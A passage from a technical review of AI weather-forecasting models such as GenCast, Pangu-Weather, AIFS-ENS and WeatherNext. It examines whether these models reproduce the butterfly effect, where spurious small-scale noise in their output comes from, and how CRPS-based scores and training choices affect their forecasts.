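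In the 2.5 km run, DKE rose about 100,000-fold in the first 12 hours:

log₂(100,000) ≈ 16.6 doublings

720 minutes / 16.6 ≈ 43 minutes per doubling

This is an average, and growth is fastest at the beginning. After about two days, DKE doubles roughly once a day. At that slower rate, a 100,000-fold increase would take more than 16 days.

The rise also shows that a forecaster would gain little from almost perfect observations. DKE starts at a millionth of its usual value and reaches about a tenth of that value within 12 hours. Wind differences vary as the square root of DKE, so they grow from a thousandth of today's initial errors to about a third of them in that time.

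### Six signs of the butterfly effect

Fast growth alone does not prove that a model has the butterfly effect, because random errors in the computation can also produce it. Selz and Craig therefore looked for six signs, which follow from the three-stage account of error growth:

1. **Growth rate.** Tiny errors should grow by several orders of magnitude in 12 hours.
2. **Precipitation.** The growth begins in clouds, so the most uncertain areas should be rainy. Selz and Craig compared precipitation in the quarter of the area with the highest DKE and the quarter with the lowest.
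3. **Pattern.** Ordinary errors grow in large weather systems, so a map of the early uncertainty should not resemble the one from IFS-ENS.
4. **Scale.** Uncertainty should first peak at the smallest scales that the model resolves well, then move to larger ones. The initial differences peak at about 500 km.
5. **Divergent wind.** Storm outflow and gravity waves should contribute more to the early growth than the rotational wind.
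6. **Limit.** Making the initial errors ever smaller should eventually stop extending the forecast.

In the AI experiments, Pangu-Weather and Aurora showed no fast growth, while GenCast and GraphCast showed at least some. FourCastNet and NeuralGCM showed none on an ordinary processor (CPU) but at least some on a graphics processor (GPU).

| Sign | ICON | AI runs without fast growth | AI runs with fast growth, including GenCast |
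|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in 12 hours | about 100,000-fold at 2.5 km, somewhat less on coarser grids | slow, or a slight decrease | faster than normal, but only weakly so in GenCast and FourCastNet |
| Link to precipitation | clear | absent | absent |
| Correlation with the IFS-ENS pattern | about 0.2 | above 0.5 | varies widely |
| Scale of the peak at 12 hours | moves to small scales | moves to larger scales | moves somewhat to smaller scales, because of noise |
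| Share of growth from divergent wind | above 50% | 30–40% | varies, but below 50% |
| Limit of prediction | 12–13 days | none | about 15–17 days in GraphCast and NeuralGCM, unclear in GenCast and FourCastNet |

ICON shows signs of the butterfly effect, at least qualitatively, even on the 80 km grid. GenCast is sharper than that version of ICON but does not show them. This counts against the idea that AI models lack the effect because they are too smooth.

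GenCast's early uncertainty looks like noise spread evenly over the map, not concentrated in rainy areas. From about two days on, however, its errors grow at nearly the same rate as ICON's, as do those of all the other AI models. This result, from a very different experiment, agrees with the GIST finding that GenCast handles synoptic error growth well.

To look for a limit, Selz and Craig ran each model except the 2.5 km ICON, which was too expensive, for 45 days from ten sizes of initial error between 100% and 0.1%. They recorded how long DKE took to reach a quarter of its saturation level. They then compared the gain from reducing large errors with the gain from reducing small ones:

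limit index = 1 − *m*₁/*m*₀

Here *m*₀ is the slope of the predictability time as initial errors shrink from 100% to 10%, and *m*₁ is the slope from 1% to 0.1%. If the first tenfold reduction added five days of predictability and the last added half a day, the index would be 0.9. An index of 1 means that the last reduction adds no time, and 0 means that it adds as much as the first.

The three coarser ICON versions level off at 12 to 13 days. The AI runs without fast growth have an index close to zero, so in these models smaller errors always give a longer forecast. If DKE doubled once a day, for example, each tenfold cut in the wind errors would reduce DKE a hundredfold and add 6.6 days to the forecast. GenCast's growth begins to speed up only when the initial errors are below 0.5% of their present size, whereas in ICON this happens at about 10%. Selz and Craig call the significance of the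 GenCast result unclear.

A single starting date is enough to show a difference in growth of several orders of magnitude, although the map correlations could vary from case to case. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) provide broader evidence in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*. They started 16-member ensembles once a month throughout 2020 and 2021 with an AI model they had trained on ERA5, and found no fast growth. They also trained a diffusion model similar to GenCast on the output of PlaSim, a simplified climate model, and ran it with the same random numbers for every member. The diffusion model lacked the butterfly effect that PlaSim has.

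### Noise from the processor

Selz and Craig attribute the fast growth in the second group to numerical noise. At small scales, DKE in these models jumps in the first 12 hours, then stops growing at a tenth of its physical limit or less until at least the third day.

The noise probably comes from the GPU, where rounding errors can be larger than the tiny differences in the starting state. A GPU can also give slightly different results when it repeats the same calculation. On a CPU, the fast error growth disappeared completely in FourCastNet and NeuralGCM, while GraphCast's uncertainty fell to about a fifth. Pangu-Weather behaved the same on both. Selz and Craig had no CPU run of GenCast, so they could not check how much of its noise comes from the hardware.

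Another check would be to run GenCast several times with the same seed and starting state. Any spread between the runs would then have to come from the computation. Hassanzadeh and colleagues did this with Pangu-Weather, which has no random input, and DKE stayed at zero. When they switched to a less precise number format, small errors grew noticeably faster.

This numerical noise differs from the flat tail that Kim and colleagues found, and either fault can occur without the other. Pangu-Weather has too little small-scale energy and no injected noise, yet it also lacks the butterfly effect. Correcting GenCast's mesoscale alone would therefore probably not give it the strict butterfly effect.

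### What the training data leave out

Since architecture, size and sharpness made no difference, Selz and Craig looked at what the six AI models have in common, which is that all were trained or fine-tuned on analyses. By ECMWF's estimate, an analysis differs from the true atmosphere by about a thousand times as much as the members in the experiment differed from each other. The training data therefore contain no examples of what happens when two real atmospheres differ by only 0.1% of today's analysis errors.

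If many true states of the atmosphere are compatible with one analysis, a model that minimises squared error learns to forecast the average of what follows from them. A tiny change in the analysis hardly changes which true states are compatible with it, so the average hardly changes either. Selz and Craig conclude that even a perfectly trained deterministic model should give similar forecasts from two nearly identical analyses. Similar reasoning applies to GenCast, although it learns a range of outcomes rather than their average. A tiny change in the analysis should barely change that range, and with the same random numbers GenCast will usually produce nearly the same outcome. GenCast could therefore fail the fixed-seed test even if it had learned its task perfectly.

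Hassanzadeh and colleagues agree that the training data are responsible but dispute that errors in the analyses are the main cause. PlaSim's output contains no observation errors, and AI models trained on it still lack the butterfly effect. They instead blame coarse-graining, the omission of small scales, fast changes or some variables from the training data.

They tested this on Lorenz 96, a set of equations that couples 8 slow, large-scale variables to 256 fast, small-scale ones. All their networks had the same design and were trained to minimise squared error. Some were trained only on the slow variables at widely spaced times. These networks forecast the large scales well, and their errors grew at the same rate however small they were at the start. Other networks were trained on every variable at every time step of the equations. Their small errors grew much faster, roughly as they do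 in the equations, but their forecasts of the large scales were about seven times worse. Because only the data differed, this is strong evidence that training on squared error does not by itself remove the butterfly effect.

The evidence from a real weather model is weaker. Pangu-Weather consists of four networks, with steps of 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours, and Hassanzadeh and colleagues ran each one continuously. The 24-hour network gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days and showed no fast growth of tiny errors. In the 1-hour network, errors grew quickly at small scales first and then spread to larger ones, but its forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days. It also feeds its own errors back into the forecast 24 times as often as the 24-hour network, which could explain much of the lost skill.

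Hassanzadeh and colleagues do not claim that the 1-hour network has the real butterfly effect. The fastest growth was not necessarily where it rained, so the network would probably fail Selz and Craig's second test. Its spread at the smallest scales also exceeded the physical limit, and part of the growth near the poles came from the model becoming unstable.

The two explanations are partly compatible. If an analysis misrepresents a cloud or omits it, two weather situations can look the same in the training data but develop differently. The PlaSim experiment also shows that removing observation errors is not enough. GenCast has both problems because it was trained on ERA5 and forecasts in 12-hour steps, about the time that differences between clouds take to develop fully.

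### Training on tiny errors

Selz and Craig propose using a physics-based model to supply the missing examples. Researchers would run a model such as ICON many times from almost identical states and train a stochastic AI model on the resulting ensembles. They could use the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which compares a forecast distribution with what happened. Sidik (2023) had already mentioned artificially generated training data as a possible remedy in *AI meets its match*, a news report on the pilot study.

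Such a model would start every ensemble member from the same state and use different random numbers to create the spread. To test it, researchers would have to vary the seed, as in an ordinary GenCast ensemble. A test with a fixed seed could miss the effect, because the model would have learned to use its random input to reproduce the growth of tiny errors.

However, the model would be of little use for practical forecasting. It would learn the spread only for the size of initial error in its training data. If that size was 0.1% of today's errors, its forecasts from a real analysis would be far too confident at first. It would also imitate ICON, including any faults in ICON's simulation of clouds, rather than the real atmosphere.

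A deterministic model would be harder to train because it would need pairs of almost identical weather situations. These are extremely rare in the historical record, although an AI model may be able to use similar situations in smaller regions. A finer reanalysis would probably not help enough, because its states would still contain large errors. Selz and Craig say that one very long, detailed simulation might work in theory, since its states would be known exactly, but they doubt that anyone could make it long enough or build a large enough network. The PlaSim result suggests that the stored data must also keep the small and fast motions.

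### Evidence for a longer limit

The argument so far has used ICON as the standard, but physics-based models could overstate the influence of small scales on large ones, a possibility Vonich and Hakim (2026) raise in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*. They searched for the starting states from which GraphCast would forecast the real weather most accurately. They started with ERA5, ran a forecast, compared it with what happened, calculated how each number in the starting state had affected the error, and adjusted the state to reduce the error. They repeated this many times, gradually extending the forecast.

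They did this for 732 starting times, two for every day of 2020. The mean squared error ten days ahead fell by 86% on average, and by at least 77% in every case. For 61 of these starting times, they used more precise arithmetic and optimised over 32 days. Those forecasts of the large-scale pattern stayed above the usual correlation threshold for usefulness for 27.5 days and kept some skill until day 33. Vonich and Hakim infer that rapid growth of small-scale errors may affect the large scales only weakly. If so, it is not necessarily a fault that AI models lack this growth.

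The results do not refute a two-week limit on forecasts. The method requires data on the weather being forecast, so it works only in hindsight. It can also produce a starting state that compensates for GraphCast's errors or for disturbances that GraphCast does not simulate, such as those from later thunderstorms. Part of the gain depends on GraphCast. When Vonich and Hakim gave the same starting states to Pangu-Weather, the error at four days fell by 21%, compared with 62% in GraphCast. However, Pangu-Weather could use only part of the optimised information, so the difference is not all due to GraphCast's errors.

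The optimisation did more than fit arbitrary numbers. The starting state had only about 1.6% as many adjustable values as the 32-day forecast had to match. The average correction was also physically plausible, since it strengthened the tropical circulation in which air rises near the equator and sinks in the subtropics. But adding this average correction to ERA5 reduced the error by only 1–2%. Nearly all the improvement came from adjustments specific to each date, which forecasters have no known way to find in time.

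Vonich and Hakim also define the limit differently. They use the lead time beyond which changing the starting state no longer reduces a single forecast's error, whereas Selz and Craig measure how quickly almost identical forecasts separate. A suitable starting state for a 30-day forecast could exist even if no realistic observing system could identify it.

In a separate experiment, Vonich and Hakim changed GraphCast's starting states by about 25% of the usual analysis error and found that the differences did not grow rapidly early on. According to the 2022 study by Selz and colleagues, fast growth through clouds dominates only when the differences are below about 10% of that error. Differences of 25% might therefore grow mainly in the ordinary way even in a physics-based model.

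In *Butterfly Effect and Predictability of Global AI Weather Models*, Jeremy Cheuk-Hin Leung (2026; not the Leung who studied Lorenz's turbulence model) argues that current AI models do have a butterfly effect. The evidence is a case study of Typhoon Khanun, which followed an unusual zigzag track in 2023. Under certain conditions, Pangu-Weather's forecasts of the track were sensitive to changes in the starting state.

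That is compatible with Selz and Craig's results. Errors in Pangu-Weather do grow exponentially, and a small shift at a critical moment can change a storm's path. This is sensitive dependence, the broader meaning of "butterfly effect". Leung also mentions the counterargument that denying the butterfly effect would wrongly imply that the atmosphere in these models is infinitely predictable. Selz and Craig accept that implication for Pangu-Weather, but only in the sense that a smaller initial error always allows a longer forecast. To show that this is wrong, Leung would need to find a point at which shrinking the initial error no longer lengthens the forecast. Selz and Craig found no such point, even at 0.1% of today's errors.

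## Whether other ways of adding randomness avoid the problem

Smoother noise probably helps, but it does not remove small-scale errors by itself. In September 2026 Chen and colleagues compared four AI ensembles with ECMWF's IFS-ENS. GenCast and AIFS-ENS, which use spatially uncorrelated noise, gained energy at small scales during the forecast, while FourCastNet 3 and NeuralGCM-ENS, which use smoother noise, did not. However, the developers of the latter two models also trained them with a score that treats each scale of motion separately, and experiments at ECMWF and Google suggest that such training matters too.

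### Four AI ensembles and their noise

Chen and colleagues ran AIFS-ENS, FourCastNet 3 and NeuralGCM-ENS themselves and downloaded GenCast's forecasts from Google. All the forecasts started at 00 UTC on 26 June 2021, and they followed each 50-member ensemble for five days. They put the 500 hPa winds on a common one-degree grid, which can represent waves as short as about 220 km (*n* = 179). Every model used its randomness in the ordinary way, so the comparison, like the GIST study, concerns practical forecasts rather than the growth of tiny errors.

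GenCast's white noise lies on the same 0.25-degree grid as its forecast. AIFS-ENS also uses uncorrelated noise, but draws it on the coarser internal grid where its transformer works. That grid has 40,320 points about 110 km apart, compared with 542,080 in the finished forecast (Lang, Alexe and colleagues, 2024, *AIFS-CRPS*). A small network converts the random numbers at each internal point into settings that rescale the transformer's intermediate values there. The model then computes six hours of weather in a single pass. At that spacing, the noise contains no wavelengths shorter than about 220 km, so the rest of the network has to produce all finer detail in the forecast.

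FourCastNet 3, from the chip maker Nvidia, is a successor to the FourCastNet that Selz and Craig tested. It builds its noise from spherical harmonics with random amplitudes, so neighbouring points receive similar values. The pattern also changes gradually over time. A simple rule with this effect, applied to each harmonic, is:

next amplitude = φ × current amplitude + √(1 − φ²) × new random number

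With φ = 0.9, for example, the pattern after four steps still has a correlation of 0.66 with the original, and its overall strength stays the same. ECMWF's physics-based ensemble perturbs its model with similarly smooth random fields.

In the hybrid NeuralGCM-ENS, a physics-based core solves the equations for the large-scale flow on a 1.4-degree grid, and a neural network estimates the effect of processes too small for that grid. The model feeds smooth random fields into the neural network and into the encoder, which converts the starting analysis into the model's own variables. Training determines how far the fields' correlations extend in space and time. All ensemble members start from the same analysis, so their differences at hour 0 come from the encoder's noise.

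### What happened to the small scales

At wavenumbers below about 50, or wavelengths above 800 km, energy changed in all four AI ensembles much as it did in IFS-ENS. The differences appeared at smaller scales:

| Ensemble | Source of differences | Small-scale energy during the forecast | Amount of small-scale energy | Spread at 400 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFS-ENS | perturbed starting states and physics | falls | slope near −3 | saturated from the start |
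| GenCast | uncorrelated noise | rises | slope near −3 | close to IFS-ENS |
| AIFS-ENS | uncorrelated noise on a coarser grid | rises | slope near −3 | close to IFS-ENS |
| FourCastNet 3 | noise correlated in space and time | stays near its starting level, with an artificial peak at about 400 km | slope near −3 | close to IFS-ENS |
| NeuralGCM-ENS | correlated noise and a physics-based core | falls, but less than in IFS-ENS | too little above *n* ≈ 70 | less than a tenth of IFS-ENS, with no growth |

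In NeuralGCM-ENS, correlated noise still produced a noise-like spread at the first time step. Above *n* = 100, the model's DKE fell over the next few hours before levelling off. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the noise in the encoder, which disturbs the starting state without accounting for the balances between pressure and wind in the real atmosphere.

At larger scales, the spread of NeuralGCM-ENS, AIFS-ENS and FourCastNet 3 started below that of IFS-ENS and reached it after about 12 hours. GenCast matched IFS-ENS from its first output, but that output comes 12 hours into the forecast, so its apparent advantage may come only from its longer time step.

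Chen and colleagues interpret the falling energy in IFS-ENS as energy moving from small scales to large ones, as it does in two-dimensional turbulence. They conclude that GenCast, AIFS-ENS and FourCastNet 3 fail to reproduce this transfer. But a change in energy does not show where the energy went. At each wavenumber, several processes contribute:

change in KE = net energy from other scales + energy released by rising and sinking air − energy lost to friction and filters

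To measure the transfer, researchers would have to calculate the first term on the right separately.

IFS-ENS also has more small-scale energy to lose, because its starting states contain noise from observation errors. The AI ensembles started from an unperturbed analysis, so their small-scale energy may be close to correct if it stays near its starting level, as it does in FourCastNet 3.

The falling energy in NeuralGCM-ENS is also ambiguous. The model's physics-based core filters waves above *n* = 80 to keep the calculation stable, and Chen and colleagues suspect that this filter contributes to the missing energy at high wavenumbers. The filter could also make the energy fall during the forecast, so the fall is weak evidence that the model moves energy between scales correctly.

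### GenCast's spectrum in the two studies

Chen and colleagues judge GenCast more favourably than Kim and colleagues at GIST do. Chen's team found that GenCast's energy at 500 hPa falls with a slope near −3 down to 220 km, whereas Kim's team found a flat mesoscale spectrum at 300 hPa.

The coarser grid explains part of the difference. White noise on GenCast's own grid has most of its variance at wavelengths that the one-degree grid cannot hold. The share that remains is

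(180 / 721)² ≈ 6%

The remapping also averages about 16 of GenCast's grid cells into one, which weakens the shortest remaining waves.

A little noise could also go unnoticed within the range that Chen and colleagues did examine. In the earlier example, noise has 1% of the real energy at *n* = 100 and rises with *n*, so it would have about 10% at *n* = 179. That would barely alter the slope on a logarithmic plot, but it would show in a plot of the change since the start, which is where Chen and colleagues found GenCast's gain.

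A slope of −3 doesn't prove that a model is realistic either, because aircraft measurements give about −5/3 in the mesoscale. Between *n* = 100 and *n* = 179, energy falls by a factor of 5.7 with a slope of −3 and 2.6 with a slope of −5/3. GenCast agrees with IFS-ENS at 500 hPa, but the spectra of both models could be too steep.

Using only one starting date matters less at these scales than at planetary ones. All the ensembles also forecast the same weather, so an unusual day alone cannot explain why some gained energy and others lost it. However, Chen and colleagues chose a stormy day, so GenCast's gain could differ in size on a calmer day or in another season.

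The difference in height is another likely reason, but results from higher up do not show a simple pattern. *Cast3* (Nai, Pan and colleagues, 2026), a paper on another diffusion ensemble, examined the wind at 200 hPa, about 12 km up, in 38 forecasts from June to December 2023. After ten days, GenCast had much less small-scale energy than the analysis. Nai and colleagues suggest that the cause is the limited resolution of ERA5, the data on which GenCast was trained.

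This result is evidence against a large energy surplus that keeps increasing with height. It does not rule out noise, because a forecast can have both too little real small-scale wind and some noise. The spectrum would then lie below that of the analysis and flatten only near its end.

### Why the comparison cannot single out the noise

The split between the four models fits the idea that uncorrelated noise causes the excess energy. Uncorrelated (white) noise has most of its variance at small scales, where smooth noise has little. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals*, Google DeepMind's paper on the method behind WeatherNext 2, also notes that the location-specific noise in ECMWF's model adds fine-scale variation.

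Chen and colleagues say only that the noise "may" be the cause. With four models, they could not separate its effect from other differences, and at least two of these divide the models in exactly the same way:

| | GenCast and AIFS-ENS | FourCastNet 3 and NeuralGCM-ENS |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | uncorrelated | correlated |
| Training objective | no separate score for each scale | a separate score for each scale |
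| Final stage of training | ECMWF's operational analyses | ERA5 |

The training score for FourCastNet 3 covers every wavenumber the model can represent. In NeuralGCM-ENS, the part of the score that covers wavenumbers stops at *n* = 80, close to where the model begins to lose too much energy. *Lecture notes on Physics Informed Neural Networks, Neural Operators, and their applications* (2026) credits FourCastNet 3's training score with preventing both the blur of deterministic models and the spurious fine-scale noise of diffusion models. If that is right, FourCastNet 3's good result could come more from its training than from its smooth noise.

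A mismatch between datasets could also produce a false rise, because operational analyses contain more small-scale energy than ERA5. Chen and colleagues describe all the AI forecasts as starting from ERA5, but AIFS-ENS and the GenCast version in Google's archive finished their training on operational analyses. This mismatch could explain part of the rise in AIFS-ENS, and in GenCast if Chen and colleagues measured its change from ERA5.

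Results from ECMWF partly support this explanation. Lang and colleagues started AIFS-CRPS, the model behind AIFS-ENS, from operational states. Its spectra of temperature at 850 hPa and geopotential at 500 hPa changed little during the forecast, although geopotential had slightly too much small-scale variability. Chen and colleagues started AIFS-ENS from ERA5 and found that the wind energy kept rising.

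But a mismatch between datasets should change the energy mostly in the first few steps, after which the energy should level off. Chen and colleagues found that the total energy above *n* = 70 kept increasing in both GenCast and AIFS-ENS, so some of the rise probably has another cause. They could test this by starting AIFS-ENS from the operational analysis for the same date and repeating the calculation.

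### Errors that accumulate from step to step

ECMWF's developers found one such cause while building AIFS-CRPS. Their model, like GenCast, predicts the change in the weather and adds it to the current state. To move a small feature 100 km east, the network must create it at the new place and cancel it exactly at the old one. If the cancellation is slightly wrong, a remnant of the feature enters the next step.

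In early versions, these remnants built up. Small-scale variability in the 500 hPa geopotential increased with lead time and then spread to larger scales. By 300 hours, the contour lines on the map had become wiggly.

The developers corrected this without changing the noise. Before adding the predicted change, they now convert the current state to a grid with points about 310 km apart and back again:

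next state = smoothed current state + predicted change

The smoothing removes the fine detail in the current state, including remnants, and the network generates new detail at every step. The spectra were then stable, with only a slight excess.

GenCast does not smooth the current state, so the same kind of remnant could contribute to the slow rise in its small-scale energy. But a remnant that builds up over many steps cannot explain why GenCast's mesoscale is already flat after the first step.

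### A training score that distinguishes between scales

The usual training score for models such as AIFS-ENS is a version of the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). For two members with values *x*₁ and *x*₂ and an observed value *y*, its basic form is

CRPS = ½ (|*x*₁ − *y*| + |*x*₂ − *y*|) − ½ |*x*₁ − *x*₂|

The score improves as the members get closer to the observed value, but also as they spread further apart from each other. The training score is the average of separate scores for each point, and no part of the formula compares a point with its neighbours.

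*A multi-scale loss formulation for learning a probabilistic model with proper score* (Lang, Leutbecher and Maciel, 2025) uses sine waves to demonstrate the problem. The forecast waves and the "observed" wave all had the same height but random positions. The ordinary score was the same whether or not the forecast waves had the right wavelength. When the researchers split the waves into three ranges of scale and scored each range separately, the score was best when the forecast waves had the observed wavelength.

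A separate score also gives small errors in fine detail more weight. Suppose the wind somewhere varies by 10 m/s because of large weather systems and by 1 m/s because of small eddies. If a model makes the eddies 50% too strong, the total variation rises only from 10.05 to 10.11 m/s, or 0.6%. In a score for the small scales alone, the error would be the full 50%.

To test the idea in a weather model, Lang and colleagues trained two versions of AIFS-CRPS with the same uncorrelated noise. One used the ordinary score. After the first stage of training, the other switched to a score with two parts, one for a smoothed version of each field and one for the detail that smoothing removes. They trained both versions only on ERA5 and started the forecasts from it, so a mismatch between datasets could not create an excess.

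In eight-member forecasts for every day of 2019, the two versions had nearly identical skill. After only 12 hours, the version with the ordinary score had too much small-scale variability compared with ERA5, while the version with the new score was much closer to ERA5. The improvement was greatest in smooth fields, such as geopotential at 500 hPa, and smaller in temperature at 850 hPa. Even with the new score, some excess variability remained at the smallest scales.

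This is stronger evidence about cause than the comparison of four models, because the noise and the network stayed the same. It shows that the training score strongly affects how much small-scale variability a model with uncorrelated noise produces. The noise could still be harmful, because the new score may only have made the network filter it out more thoroughly, and the paper's spectra cover geopotential and temperature but not wind.

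ECMWF researchers have since tried other scores. *On the sensitivity of machine-learned probabilistic weather forecast models to scale-aware scoring* (Lang, Leutbecher and Hatfield, 2026) compares the spectra from twelve training set-ups of a one-degree AIFS-CRPS. Some set-ups scored smoothed fields and fine detail separately, as before. Others split each field into waves before scoring it. One of these scores measures errors in both the strength and the position of every wave. Another measures only errors in strength, so it does not penalise a wave in the wrong place.

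This preliminary study concludes that every method that explicitly accounted for scale made the forecasts more realistic. The differences between the methods probably come largely from how much weight each one gives to each scale. GenCast's training currently has no weight for the size of a weather feature, which suggests that Google could test adding one without replacing the diffusion method.

A better score can correct the amount of small-scale energy, but it would not provide examples of fast error growth. Selz and Craig propose taking those examples from ensembles with almost identical starting states.

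### One noise vector for the whole globe

Google changed the noise much more radically in WeatherNext 2. Its method, the Functional Generative Network (FGN), draws 32 random numbers for each member at each six-hour step, while GenCast starts each step from about 87 million. The same 32 numbers affect every point on the globe by adjusting the network's settings, so each member in effect comes from a slightly different version of the model.

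FGN produces a forecast in one pass per step, without denoising. Google trained four separate networks and has each one generate a quarter of the members, to represent uncertainty about the model itself. Each network has about 180 million parameters, compared with GenCast's 57 million, but FGN produces a 15-day forecast eight times as fast. FGN had a better CRPS than GenCast for 99.9% of the combinations of variable, height and lead time that Google tested, with an average improvement of 6.5%.

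The method's input has no random differences between neighbouring points, so leftover white noise cannot explain any excess fine-scale energy in its output. Yet some of its fields have an excess. In *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals*, Google DeepMind found that the spectrum of geopotential at 500 hPa had extra fine-scale energy and a spike at a wavelength of around 100 km. Both were more pronounced than in GenCast, although tiny compared with the energy of the large weather systems. The spectrum of humidity at 700 hPa, however, closely matched that of the operational analysis, even after 15 days.

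The spike lies close to the spacing of the internal mesh, which has the same layout as GenCast's. The mesh also appears as a faint honeycomb in maps of humidity at 300 hPa. The developers suspect that the noise vector's 32 numbers may be slightly too few, causing the network to create false links between nearby points. They suggest that a somewhat longer vector might help.

Together with the ECMWF experiment, FGN fills two gaps in the comparison by Chen and colleagues:

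| | No separate score for each scale | Separate score for each scale |
|---|---|---|
| **Uncorrelated noise** | GenCast and AIFS-ENS: wind energy at small scales rises | AIFS-CRPS with the two-part score: excess much smaller in geopotential, but not gone |
| **Correlated or global noise** | FGN: excess and a spike in geopotential | FourCastNet 3: wind energy stays near its starting level; NeuralGCM-ENS: energy falls and is too low |

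If uncorrelated noise were the only cause, FGN would have no excess and the two-part score would make little difference. A combination of causes, including the training score and the internal mesh, therefore fits the table better. The table mixes variables, heights and very different networks, so it cannot show how much each cause contributes. U-Cast, which adds randomness by switching off random parts of its network, is consistent with this explanation because it also has excess small-scale power in wind and geopotential.

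WeatherNext 3 keeps the global noise vector. Google trained two networks instead of four and restored some of the lost variety with dropout, which switches off random parts of a network. Each ensemble member gets its own random selection at every forecast step, but all members share one selection during training so that the network cannot learn to rely on dropout for its spread. The model now forecasts surface variables every hour on a 0.1-degree grid, but winds higher up are still on a 0.25-degree grid.

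Google's paper on the model, *WeatherNext 3*, reports two kinds of artefact. The first is hexagonal patterns from the internal mesh, which appear in most variables and are worst in precipitation and in the forecasts for weather stations. They remain visible in the average of all 64 members. Averaging would weaken independent noise by a factor of eight (the square root of 64), so these patterns must be largely the same from member to member.

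The other artefact comes from the noise vector itself. In the station forecasts, one member can be slightly warmer or colder than the ensemble average over the whole globe. When the model draws a new vector six hours later, this offset changes, and temperatures jump everywhere at once. Distant points vary together too much because they share a single set of random numbers, whereas with white noise even neighbouring points vary too independently.

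Google attributes both artefacts to training on a pointwise CRPS, which lets the model improve its score at each point while getting the relationships between points wrong. In the main text, Google evaluates these relationships using maps, cyclone forecasts and rainfall averaged over larger areas. The model's advantage on rainfall did not systematically shrink as the areas grew. None of these tests would reveal noise in the wind at 300 hPa, so they cannot show whether WeatherNext 3 avoids the flat mesoscale.

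### Noise in the model's internal representation

Other developers add randomness to a model's internal, or latent, representation of the weather and control the scale at which it enters. Schreck, Chapman and colleagues (2025), in *Controllable Probabilistic Forecasting with Stochastic Decomposition Layers*, did this with WXFormer, a deterministic model. WXFormer first condenses the weather onto coarser and coarser grids, then rebuilds the forecast in stages. The researchers add noise at three of these stages, on grids with points roughly 790, 390 and 200 km apart in the middle latitudes:

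new value = old value + 0.235 × random number × member's factor × learned factor

The random number differs from point to point, while the member's factor comes from a random vector that applies to the whole globe, so the method combines GenCast's kind of noise with FGN's. Even on the finest of the three grids, the noise contains no waves shorter than about 400 km, so it cannot directly perturb the mesoscale as the GIST team defines it. The later stages could still create errors at those scales, as FGN's mesh does.

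Training the new parts and adjusting the rest of WXFormer took less than 2% of the computing power needed to train the original model. In forecasts for 2022, the ensemble's CRPS was competitive with that of IFS-ENS. Varying the noise in the coarse stages mainly changed the large weather patterns, and varying it in the finest stage changed mesoscale detail.

That control would help researchers find the cause of a flat spectrum. They could switch off the noise at one stage, keep everything else the same and see whether the excess small-scale energy disappears.

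*PuYun-LDM* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the diffusion method but applies it to compressed weather fields. One network compresses the fields, a diffusion model generates the next change in compressed form, and a decoder turns the result back into a map. The model therefore never adds random noise directly to the forecast grid.

Compression can also create fine-scale errors, because a diffusion model has difficulty with irregular detail in the compressed data. To limit this, Wu and colleagues sometimes remove the finest detail during training and have the decoder reconstruct a map smoothed to match. They choose a separate cut-off for each variable so that each keeps the same share of its spectral content. With a common cut-off, humidity would lose much more than geopotential, which is smoother. The resulting ensemble was more accurate than ECMWF's at short lead times and comparable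 at longer ones, but those scores do not measure the wind's energy at each scale.

Cast3 provides more direct evidence that a diffusion model need not have a flat mesoscale. Nai and colleagues first average many diffusion forecasts, which preserves the predictable large-scale pattern but blurs the detail. They then generate one more forecast from random noise, pulling its large scales towards that average at each denoising step and leaving the diffusion model free to fill in the small scales. As the lead time increases, they restrict the pull to larger and larger scales, because the averaged forecasts agree on less.

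After ten days, the spectrum of the 200 hPa wind in this forecast closely matched that of the analysis, with a slope near −3 at synoptic scales and −5/3 in the mesoscale. Nai and colleagues take this as a sign of real mesoscale motion, but adding a small amount of noise to a steep spectrum also makes the slope shallower. A stricter test would be to compare the small-scale wind with the terrain and the larger flow, as the GIST team did for GenCast.

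## Why forecast scores do not show the flaw, and what it costs users

Small-scale noise barely affects the usual forecast scores. Researchers compute most of these scores one grid point at a time, and the error at each point comes mainly from large weather systems. GenCast can therefore score very well and still have an unrealistic mesoscale. The flaw is more likely to affect people who need something the scores don't measure, such as how sharply the wind changes over a short distance.

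### GenCast's record

Price and colleagues compared GenCast with IFS-ENS for 2019, using 50 members for each ensemble. GenCast had a better CRPS on 97.2% of all targets and on 99.6% of those more than 36 hours ahead. For surface variables, the improvement was often 10% to 30% over the first three to five days.

GenCast also did better than IFS-ENS on several practical tasks. For tropical cyclones, its average track one to four days ahead was about as accurate as that of an IFS-ENS forecast made 12 hours later. Price and colleagues also converted 10 m winds into power output at 5,344 wind farms and totalled it by region. GenCast's CRPS for regional wind power was about 20% better than that of IFS-ENS for the first two days. The conversion was simplified, since most turbines stand closer to 100 m above the ground.

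For extremes, they used a measure called relative economic value. If preparing for a storm costs €1 million and being caught unprepared costs €20 million, preparing pays whenever the probability of the storm is above 5%. The measure shows how much a user would save by following the forecast, on a scale from 0 (knowing only the local climate) to 1 (a perfect forecast). For heat and wind so extreme that they occur about once in 10,000 cases, GenCast had the higher value wherever either forecast was useful.

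Price and colleagues scored GenCast against ERA5, but scored IFS-ENS against ECMWF's operational analysis. Google DeepMind repeated the comparison for 2023 in *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals*, using the operational analysis as the reference for both models, and the results still held.

Newer models have caught up with GenCast or overtaken it. FGN, the method behind WeatherNext 2, gained about another 24 hours of lead time on cyclone tracks, partly because its shorter time step makes storms easier to follow. According to *FourCastNet 3* (2025), Nvidia's model matches or slightly beats GenCast at short lead times on 15 of 16 variables, but GenCast is better at predicting temperature near the ground. The model in *Sonny-ENS* (2026) beats the operational GenCast on 69% of targets, although FGN remains ahead of both.

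### What CRPS and the spread/skill ratio measure

For a whole ensemble, the two-member formula for CRPS becomes:

CRPS = average |member − observation| − ½ × average |member − other member|

The second term rewards spread. Without it, an ensemble would score best by placing all its members at the same value. A single forecast has no second term, so its CRPS is its absolute error. The score has the same units as the forecast variable, and lower is better. On average, an ensemble gets its best score when its probabilities are correct.

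The spread/skill ratio shows whether an ensemble is as uncertain as it should be:

spread/skill = √(average variance between members) / √(average squared error of the ensemble mean)

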